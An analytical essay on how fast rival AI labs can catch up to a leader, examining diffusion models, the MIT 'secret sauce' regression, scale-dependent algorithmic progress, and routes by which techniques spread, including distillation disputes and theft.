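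The equation also shows why the argument about leaks matters. In Gan's example, the follower's own research is about 0.13 times as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability, and δ is 0.106. If both projects move at steady speeds, these values give a calendar lag of about 8.2 months. Suppose both projects' research becomes ten times faster.

- If δ stays the same, as Kokotajlo expected, the gap eventually becomes ten times as large and the lag returns to 8.2 months.
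- If δ also becomes ten times larger, as Davidson expected, the gap stays the same size and the lag falls to about 25 days.

Kokotajlo's automatic shrinkage appears in the equation too. Right after the speed-up, the gap has not changed, but at the new pace it amounts to less than a month of research. With δ unchanged, the leader needs about a year to rebuild it to six months of research at that pace. If research keeps accelerating, the leader never fully rebuilds it. With the same values, the lag settles at about 6.3 months if the pace of research doubles every year, and about 3.9 months if it doubles every three months.

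### How long a stopped leader stays in front

When the leader stops, it adds nothing to the gap, and the follower reduces the gap by its whole monthly progress:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The follower's speed is a + δG, and it falls as the gap closes. It starts at a + δG₀, where G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and it has dropped to a by the time the follower draws level. In between it decays exponentially at the rate δ. The catch-up time is therefore the time that an exponential decay takes to get from the first speed to the second:

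catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln((a + δG₀)/a) = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a).

In Gan's example, the follower's own research starts at about 0.0014 a month on the capability index, δ is 0.106 and the gap is 0.058. Copying therefore adds about 0.0062 a month at first, more than four times as much as the follower's own research. The follower's total speed falls by a factor of 5.4 by the time the follower catches up, after about 16 months. It closes 58 percent of the gap in the first six months and 88 percent in the first year, then takes almost four more months to close the last 12 percent.

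Gan's full model gives 12 months instead of 16 because the follower's research also speeds up, reaching about 2.3 times its starting pace by the end of the year.

The more a follower depends on copying, the more its catch-up time differs from its lag. If it copies nothing and does research at a constant speed, its catch-up time equals its lag.

A follower with more computing power depends less on copying. Gan keeps the lag at six months and varies the follower's own research. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips does research half as fast.

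| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Computing power this implies, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | about 2% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 50% | none | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 100% | none | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. It catches up in 4.4 months, less than its six-month lag, because it has more chips than the leader had when doing the same work.

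The follower in the main example does research as if it had less than 2 percent of the leader's computing power. The 12-month figure therefore applies to a follower that is very weak at independent research but very good at copying. If the leader stopped, a well-equipped rival the same distance behind would catch up much sooner.

More chips can also shorten the catch-up time without changing the gap. Suppose both projects agree to pause but continue to install chips. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it restarts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it restarts after two years, it needs 5.7 months. An observer comparing the two projects' models would see no change over those two years.

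Better security gives limited help to a leader that has stopped. If the leader halves the rate of diffusion, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.

### Which of these numbers are guesses

Gan calls the example illustrative, and its six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says the American lead over China seems to be about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

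The estimate of how much the follower copies depends heavily on the assumed lag. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up time and a four-month lag imply that copying supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress. With an eight-month lag, the share falls to 58 percent. The AI Futures Project considers both lags plausible.

Nobody has directly measured the two parameters that matter most, the rate of diffusion (δ) and the speed of the follower's own research (a). The square-root rule for computing power and the doubling of chips every six months are also assumptions. Gan also assumes that diffusion closes the same share of the gap each month, however large the gap is. A follower might close a smaller share by copying if it is too far behind to understand or run the leader's methods, and a larger share if it is just behind.

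The closest available evidence comes from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026). It uses data from LM Arena, a site where people compare competing models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind competitors. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would diminishing returns, since a developer that is weak in a category may have easier improvements left to make there.

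Raman and colleagues also found that developers keep their particular strengths over time, even as more of them cluster near the top. Gan's single index of capability cannot represent these strengths. A company might be six months behind in one kind of work and ahead in another, so it would have a different catch-up time for each.

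## How much of a leading lab's advantage is secret technique?

Secrecy helps a leading lab only if it has techniques its rivals lack, so the size of its secret advantage matters as much as the speed of leaks. The most direct attempt to measure that advantage is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT. They conclude that scale, rather than proprietary technology, drives frontier progress. They are probably right that computation is the largest single factor, but their results provide much less evidence about how far one leading lab's secrets put it ahead of another.

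### Splitting a test score into parts

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they recorded the computation used in training and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted one equation to all the models:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

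The log-odds of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), a scale on which an extra point counts for more near 0 or 100 percent. The compute term measures the benefit of a bigger training run, and ten times the computation raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. The period effect measures how much models in general improved at the same compute across three periods of roughly a year each, and it represents techniques that the whole field shares. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models score than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is what is specific to a single model.

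Any effect can be converted into an equivalent multiple of compute. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first period with the same compute. Since a tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds by 0.79, shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

The most efficient company got 61 times as much out of its computation as small developers did. Among models from the same company, efficiency differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Both gaps are small compared with the growth in computation behind the top-scoring model, which was about 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarize as 80 to 90 percent at the frontier. Across all 809 models, however, compute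 explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores, and the model-specific remainder explains 47 percent.

### Why technique matters more in small models

Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6 percent, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 18.0 percent with about one-fiftieth of the computation. According to the equation, using that much less computation should have lowered the score by 1.4 in log-odds. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two developers added 0.8. A company that wants the same score from a smaller run can get it only through better technique. At the frontier, a company can combine better technique with a far bigger run, and the bigger run has contributed more.

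Careful selection of training data, an important technique, also helps small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from almost any text and needs a lot of it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports this with more than 500 training runs. The best models trained with 10^20 operations used only the top 3 percent of the available text, while the best trained with 10^23 operations used about 30 percent. A secret method for filtering data is therefore worth more to a company that makes small, cheap models than to one trying to build the most capable model.

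### Does the 80 to 90 percent describe a lead?

The frontier percentages are shares of a model's whole performance, not of the difference between a leader and a follower. If two labs train with the same amount of compute and one gets a higher score, compute explains none of the difference, even if it accounts for 88 percent of each model's performance.

The percentages also depend on how much computation closed models used, which their developers rarely disclose. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from LifeArchitect.AI, including one of 10^27.6 operations, or about 4 × 10^27, for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, about one-sixtieth as much, though it labels the figure low-precision. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations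 a second at the numerical precision usually used for training. Even 100,000 of them running at that speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10^27 operations, about a third of the figure in the regression.

The result depends considerably on the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. With the LifeArchitect figure, compute contributes 2.9, more than the whole improvement, so the equation implies that GPT-4.5 is unusually inefficient. If the other coefficients stay the same, Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 cuts the contribution of compute to 1.5, or about 60 percent of the improvement. A figure of 3 × 10^26, which is more in line with the size of the cluster, gives about 80 percent. Compute remains the largest factor in both cases, but technique could account for more of the improvement than the LifeArchitect figure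 suggests.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and again found that compute mattered most. The best model in that version is DeepSeek V3, whose training compute they put at 10^25.8 operations. That is 1.7 times Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek V3 was trained with one-eleventh as many chip-hours, on less powerful chips. The overestimate probably comes from their formula, which multiplies a model's parameters by the amount of training text and by six. DeepSeek V3 uses about one in eighteen of its parameters to process each piece of text, so counting all of them greatly overstates the computation.

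Epoch AI does not include DeepSeek V3 among the models it estimates used 10^25 operations or more. If DeepSeek V3 used at most 10^25 operations, compute explains less than half of its improvement over Llama 2 70B. The second analysis therefore gives little support to the first.

### Secrets that change over time

The equation has a single developer effect for each company over the whole two and a half years. A company that discovered something valuable in 2023, lost its exclusivity in 2024 and then discovered something else would appear to have a steady advantage. If a company had a secret for only six months, most of the benefit would end up in the remainder for one or two models. If three labs privately discovered the same technique at about the same time, the equation would count it as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder includes company-specific innovations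 that vary over time. Secret techniques could therefore be worth more or less than the developer effects suggest.

Researchers may also attribute gains to compute that came from better technique, because labs usually improve their methods while enlarging their training runs, and the two effects are hard to separate in historical data. One Epoch AI researcher acknowledges a similar problem in his own work. He assumed that every lab's software was equally good, which he says could have made his estimate of progress as much as nine times too high.

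The sample also ends just before technique became more important. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data did not cover computation used while answering. Including them makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. OpenAI released GPT-5 five months after the sample ends. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, though it probably used less training computation.

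The improvement came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model could match its performance with the same $2 million of post-training but only $20 million of pretraining.

Research remained expensive despite the saving. OpenAI's spending on research computing, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A lab with less computing power would have struggled to find and test the same techniques. The sample ends in 2025, so it cannot explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

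### Which developers have the most "secret sauce"?

The companies with the largest developer effects do not lead the field. The middle column of this table shows each company's coefficient converted into a multiple of small developers' efficiency. The last column ranks the same companies using only the larger half of the major developers' models.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Rank among larger models |
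|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | 10 |
| Microsoft | 60× | 4 |
| 01.AI | 23× | 7 |
| xAI | 13× | 1 |
| OpenAI | 10× | 2 |
| Anthropic | 9× | 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7× | 8 |
| Google | 6× | 5 |
| Meta | 5× | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 6 |

Nvidia goes from first to last, which is hard to explain if the developer effect measures a general recipe that a company applies to everything it trains. The ranking of larger models looks more like the actual frontier, with xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic at the top. But in the full sample, none of these three companies is statistically distinguishable from a small developer. OpenAI's 95 percent range runs from about 0.2 to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency. The data are least informative about these three companies, whose secrets matter most to the question of catch-up.

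Nvidia and Microsoft owe much of their apparent efficiency to larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a bigger model and training the result to imitate the original. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by other models. Epoch AI notes that researchers usually leave out the computation used for the larger "teacher" model, which makes the small model look more efficient. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models and high-quality datasets in their definition of "secret sauce". But Nvidia and Microsoft both published accounts of their methods, so a developer effect can be large without involving a secret.

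DeepSeek comes last for the opposite reason. The regression overstates the computation used to train at least its best-known model, which makes the company look inefficient even though it became known for training capable models cheaply.

Developers can also raise their scores by choosing training data that resembles the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* measured the benefit by ranking web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Matching the results of training on the most similar pages would take 2.1 times as much compute with a strong public dataset, and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered text. The researchers removed test questions from the data, so this was not cheating. But models trained on data chosen for the standard benchmarks did worse on other tasks. A company could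 gain a sizable developer effect this way without making its model more capable overall.

Some models have been trained on the tests used to evaluate them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some recent base models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers absent from their input. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that mere familiarity with a type of task can make rankings misleading. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a test of difficult math problems, the spread within companies rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted math.

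A high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a lab is in the lead. GPT-4.5 had the best MMLU-Pro score in the sample, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that its release was widely seen as disappointing.

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". The same objection applies to calling everything that compute and date don't explain "secret sauce". That remainder includes private discoveries, but also public techniques that one company uses more than others, knowledge borrowed from larger models, and preparation for the test.

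### Methods that work for everyone but pay off only at scale

A leader can also benefit more than its rivals from methods that everyone knows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured the effect. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 10× at that size.

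Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The transformer's advantage keeps growing with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to training runs typical of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better way of dividing computation between a model's size and its training text, both of which help more in larger runs.

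The second change shows how such a gain grows. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for training that put most additional computation into making models larger. If C is the number of operations in a run, the rule makes the number of parameters N grow as C^0.73 and the amount of text D grow only as C^0.27. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" rule, which increases both at similar rates. They also fitted a formula for a model's loss, or prediction error:

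loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Under the older rule, a run of 10^24 operations trains a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters on only about 140 billion tokens (fragments of words). The formula gives a loss of 2.03, and nearly all of the avoidable error comes from having too little text. A model trained under the Chinchilla rule reaches the same loss with 11 billion parameters and 830 billion tokens, which takes about 5.6 × 10^22 operations, a reduction by a factor of 18.

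The same calculation for smaller runs gives much smaller savings.

| Size of run under the older rule (operations) | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^21 | 1.8× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^23 | 7.3× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

The Chinchilla paper was free for anyone to read, so its method was not a secret. But a developer limited to runs of 10^20 operations saved less than a fifth of its computation, while one planning a run of 10^24 could get the same model with about one-eighteenth of the computation. The table assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the older rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear how many did.

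The estimate for the transformer is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's researcher describes the projection to frontier scale as "heroically extrapolating". If the measured difference between the two designs' rates of improvement is off by 25 percent in either direction, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to about 36,000×. Other evidence supports the general pattern, though. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 operations and the other 20× at 10^20, and both find that the gain increases with scale. Data filtering, by contrast, is worth less in larger runs.

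These findings also make the regression harder to interpret. If a technique makes additional compute more productive, a regression with a fixed return to compute will count much of the technique's benefit as an effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the return vary over time. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.64 in log-odds in the first period and 0.80 in the last, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data neither establish the effect nor rule it out.

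Many rivals cannot afford runs large enough to benefit from such methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such rivals may also overlook a good method because it looks unremarkable in the small experiments they can run. These methods are harder to keep secret from a rival with as many chips as the leader, which can test and use them at scale. Forethought argues that large gains are easy to spot at large scale, and that even a badly built transformer would now obviously outperform an LSTM.

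### If computing power stops growing so fast

If growth in training compute slowed, differences in technique would account for more of the remaining progress. They would account for the whole gap between two labs with the same fixed amount of compute. But Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute growth does, because compute growth is its largest source. Gundlach and colleagues add that algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since the most valuable methods have needed ever larger training runs to produce their gains.

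Forethought roughly estimates this effect using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months with computation growing as it did historically. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that slower progress came from the switch to transformers.

GPT-5 improved on its predecessor without a larger training run, which is a reason to doubt that the slowdown would be immediate. But OpenAI was still expanding the computing power it used for experiments. Epoch AI also expected the post-training gains that took little compute to run out once that stage took up a large part of the training budget.

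A slowdown would make each secret last longer. In the earlier example, a secret method that halves the computation a lab needs keeps the lab ahead until a rival doubles its effective compute. That takes about 3.2 months if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, and algorithms double in efficiency every 7 months. If compute stops growing and algorithms take 13 months to double in efficiency, the lead lasts 13 months. The leader would also need longer to find its next secret.

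## How do a lab's techniques reach its rivals?

These estimates assume that nobody else learns the technique in the meantime. But a rival can read about a technique, steal it, hire someone who knows it, discover it independently, infer it from a product or train on the product's answers. Nobody has measured how fast AI techniques spread by each of these routes, but economists have measured imitation in older industries.

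### What imitation costs in other industries

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) found that legally imitating a new product cost, on average, about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. The study covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating companies supplied estimates for the other 14. The study counted research, factories and marketing as costs, and measured time from the start of the imitator's research to its first sales.

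The cost of imitation varied widely between products. For about half, it was either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of the cost of innovation. For one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, explains that in many of these cases the innovator had better know-how from long experience with related products. Patents did not reveal this know-how, and rivals could not easily get it elsewhere.

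Mansfield also collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

This example combines the two studies. Suppose a company takes two years to develop a product, and a rival learns of the project 12 to 18 months after it begins. If the rival starts at once and needs 70 percent as long, it reaches the market 5 to 11 months after the innovator. If it waits until a year after the launch, when it knows how the product works, it arrives almost two and a half years after the innovator. Early knowledge of what a competitor is attempting can therefore be worth more than full details later.

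Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked companies in 130 lines of business to rate ways of learning about a competitor's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
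| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reverse engineering is noticeably less effective for processes than for products. An AI training method is a process, and rivals can infer only some of its steps from the finished model.

Imitators also needed time and skill. Companies in 74 of 129 lines of business thought duplicating a typical unpatented process would take a year or less. In 84 lines, companies expected duplicating a major unpatented process to take one to three years. The most common estimate was that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. Imitation may be faster in AI because a technique needs no new factory, but few companies have the chips and expertise to reproduce a frontier model.

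### Publication

When a lab publishes a method, all its rivals can read it at once with almost no effort, but they may still need a lot of debugging and large training runs to benefit from it.

Labs choose what to publish, so a leader's papers seldom reveal a technique it wants to keep secret. But the leader cannot stop someone else from publishing the same idea. A follower that finds it independently may publish it for prestige, or so that outside developers will improve on its work. A technique that several labs have found therefore stays secret only until one of them decides to share it.

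### Researchers who change employer

A researcher who moves to a rival lab brings much of the knowledge that papers omit, including which ideas failed. The rival can learn this within weeks of the researcher's arrival, and pays for it through the researcher's salary.

Learning from a rival's employees matters much more in some industries than in others. In 43 of the 130 lines of business that Levin and colleagues surveyed, hiring the innovator's researchers was rated the most effective way to learn about new processes, with an average of 5.1, followed by conversations with the innovator's employees at 4.8. AI probably resembles these industries, because much of what a lab knows is unwritten judgment about training large models.

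One hire rarely knows a lab's whole training method. Magic's efficient training method, for example, combined tens of separate changes, and someone who worked on filtering data might know little about keeping a large training run stable. A follower therefore learns much more by hiring several people from different teams than by hiring one star researcher. It must also test each idea again, since a technique tuned to one lab's system may not help another's.

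### Independent rediscovery

Labs read the same papers, use similar chips and run into the same problems, so they often look for improvements in the same places. A follower that rediscovers a technique also gains a good understanding of why it works. But rediscovery is the most expensive legal route, because the follower pays for its own failed experiments.

A leader can stop being the only lab with a technique long before any particular rival finds it. Suppose each of five rivals has a 30 percent chance of finding a secret method in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that the leader is still the only one with the method is 0.7^5, or 17 percent, after one year and 3 percent after two. But any one rival has a 70 percent chance of still lacking it after the first year. The leader therefore stays ahead of most rivals unless one of them finds the method and publishes it,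 which ends the leader's advantage over all of them.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The spread of reasoning models shows how several of these routes can work together. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a difficult high-school math exam with one attempt at each, while the company's existing GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

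OpenAI also explained in the announcement roughly where the improvement came from. It had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. In this method, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. OpenAI's charts showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. The company published examples of o1-preview's chains of thought as well.

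OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, rewards, training problems or amount of computation behind o1. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw chains of thought, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of the reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that API customers had to pay for the hidden text.

Even this limited information was valuable to rivals. If a lab has ten equally promising research directions, only one of which works, and can test only one at a time, it will need to test 5.5 on average to find the right one. An announcement that identifies that direction cuts the number to one, even if it doesn't explain how to carry out the work. OpenAI had also shown that the results justified using a lot of computation on the approach.

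The Chinese company DeepSeek still had to work out what to reward and whether the model needed human examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek published its answers in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025).

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first version of R1, from its V3 base model without using human-written reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the rewards came from simple, automated rules. One checked the final answer against a known solution or by running the model's code, and another checked the format. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

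DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 with a four-stage procedure:

1. Train the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, with automatic rewards for accuracy, format and consistent language.
3. Generate many answers with the resulting model, keep the best ones, add material on other tasks and train on the combined set of about 800,000 examples.
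4. Apply reinforcement learning again to all kinds of tasks, adding rewards from models that predict human preferences.

According to the survey, the preference rewards became feasible only after the middle stages had made the model's reasoning robust. Until then, DeepSeek relied on rewards that a rule could check.

After DeepSeek published, any company with a good base model could start from this sequence. It would know that simple, checkable rewards were enough to produce strong reasoning, roughly how many examples it needed, and that it should expect problems with readability and mixed languages. OpenAI's own method may have been different and better, but rivals no longer needed it because they had one that worked.

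We cannot infer how long imitation took from the four months between OpenAI's release and DeepSeek's. OpenAI had its method for some time before announcing it, and DeepSeek may already have been working on similar ideas. The US government also alleges that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models, so R1's ability may not come entirely from independent research.

### What distillation transfers

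Distillation lets a follower learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. In its original form, the student model learns from the teacher model's full set of probabilities for each next token. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.04, the student learns both that Canberra is the right answer and that Sydney is a plausible mistake.

A rival that buys access to a model usually gets only the text. It collects prompts and the teacher's answers, then adjusts the student to reduce

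loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt and preceding tokens),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. Each example carries less information than the full probabilities would. DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability, is therefore a misleading guide to what a rival could achieve, because its developers had complete access to the teacher.

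The student learns skills that the answers demonstrate, such as how to structure a proof or repair a program, but little about tasks the follower didn't ask about. The follower also doesn't learn how the leader filtered its data, kept its training runs stable or chose its rewards. It can copy the results of those techniques for one model, but it can't use the techniques themselves to build the next one.

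For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project from November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers. They translated these with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the examples.

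A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of training on another model's output was that the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller models on them. In early 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems.

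Distillation still requires a capable student model and the chips to train it. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A lab that only imitates must wait for its rivals' new releases before it can improve further.

However, a student model can surpass its teacher. A follower can discard wrong answers, combine the best skills of several teachers, and then improve the student with its own reinforcement learning. Distillation could give the follower a good enough starting point to reach the frontier through its own research.

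### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

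According to the agencies, the companies bought access through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". They shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. They also tried to extract the models' chains of thought. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

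The agencies also object to DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Buying the data would probably have added little to that figure. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000. The figure also leaves out the much larger cost of the research that American companies funded to produce the teacher models.

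The evidence about R1 itself is weak. At least eight of the twelve American models that the agencies list as sources for R1 and V3 came out after R1, including GPT-5, which came out seven months later. The agencies may be referring to later updates of DeepSeek's models, but those eight cannot have contributed to the original R1. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but not o1, the reasoning model that R1 most resembled.

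Officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and had reasons to favor their own side's account, and the article gives no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

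The number of tokens extracted measures a company's effort rather than how much its models improved. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Without such a test, the second view seems more plausible for the models as a whole, because distillation cannot explain how DeepSeek trained a base model strong enough to learn reasoning from automatic rewards. But companies would be unlikely to evade blocks and maintain several routes of access if the data did not help, and distillation may explain much of their progress in particular skills, such as coding.

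The legal position is also disputed. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some distillation could be intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's commerce ministry alleges that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

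### Theft

A rival that steals a model's parameters gets the model itself, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips to run the model could use it without the leader's restrictions, read its full output probabilities and train it further.

A follower that stole the parameters of the leader's model would draw level with that model on the day of the theft, but would not learn from them how to build a better one. Code, training data and records of experiments would be more useful for that. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems. Such files can help a rival with every model it trains.

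Theft might save a follower years of work, but it requires a break-in or a cooperative insider. Its overall importance is hard to judge because victims may not know about the most successful thefts and may not report those they discover.

### What slows the spread

Companies surveyed by Levin and colleagues thought secrecy protected new processes better than new products. Secrecy's average rating was 4.6 out of 7 in the largest group of industries for processes, and 3.5 in the largest group for products. Companies in these groups rated being first higher, at 5.4 for processes and 5.6 for products. This suggests that an AI lab can hide a training method more easily than the abilities of a model it sells, but that secrecy will protect the lab less than continued progress will.

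Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy because they require disclosure. For two of the unpatented products that Mansfield and colleagues studied, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster because it would have revealed information the innovator was successfully hiding. Rivals could also use a patented training method inside their own data centers, where the patent holder would have difficulty detecting it.

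A lab can sue a former employee who takes confidential files, or a competitor that uses them. It is much harder to prove that a researcher used a remembered secret rather than general skill. A lawsuit also starts after the information has left the lab, and the technique may lose its value before the case ends. The threat of a suit probably protects a lab more than the suit itself, because it discourages people from taking documents and makes rivals careful about what they ask new staff.

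Restrictions on changing employers can also delay the transfer of unwritten knowledge. If researchers must wait a year before joining a competitor, the newest technique they can bring is a year old. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so labs there can offer researchers higher pay to stay but usually cannot stop them from joining a rival.

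Tighter security reduces theft and limits what each departing employee knows. A lab can divide its research so that few people know all of its techniques, and can prevent anyone from copying a model's parameters without approval. But researchers who cannot see one another's results repeat experiments and miss useful combinations of techniques.

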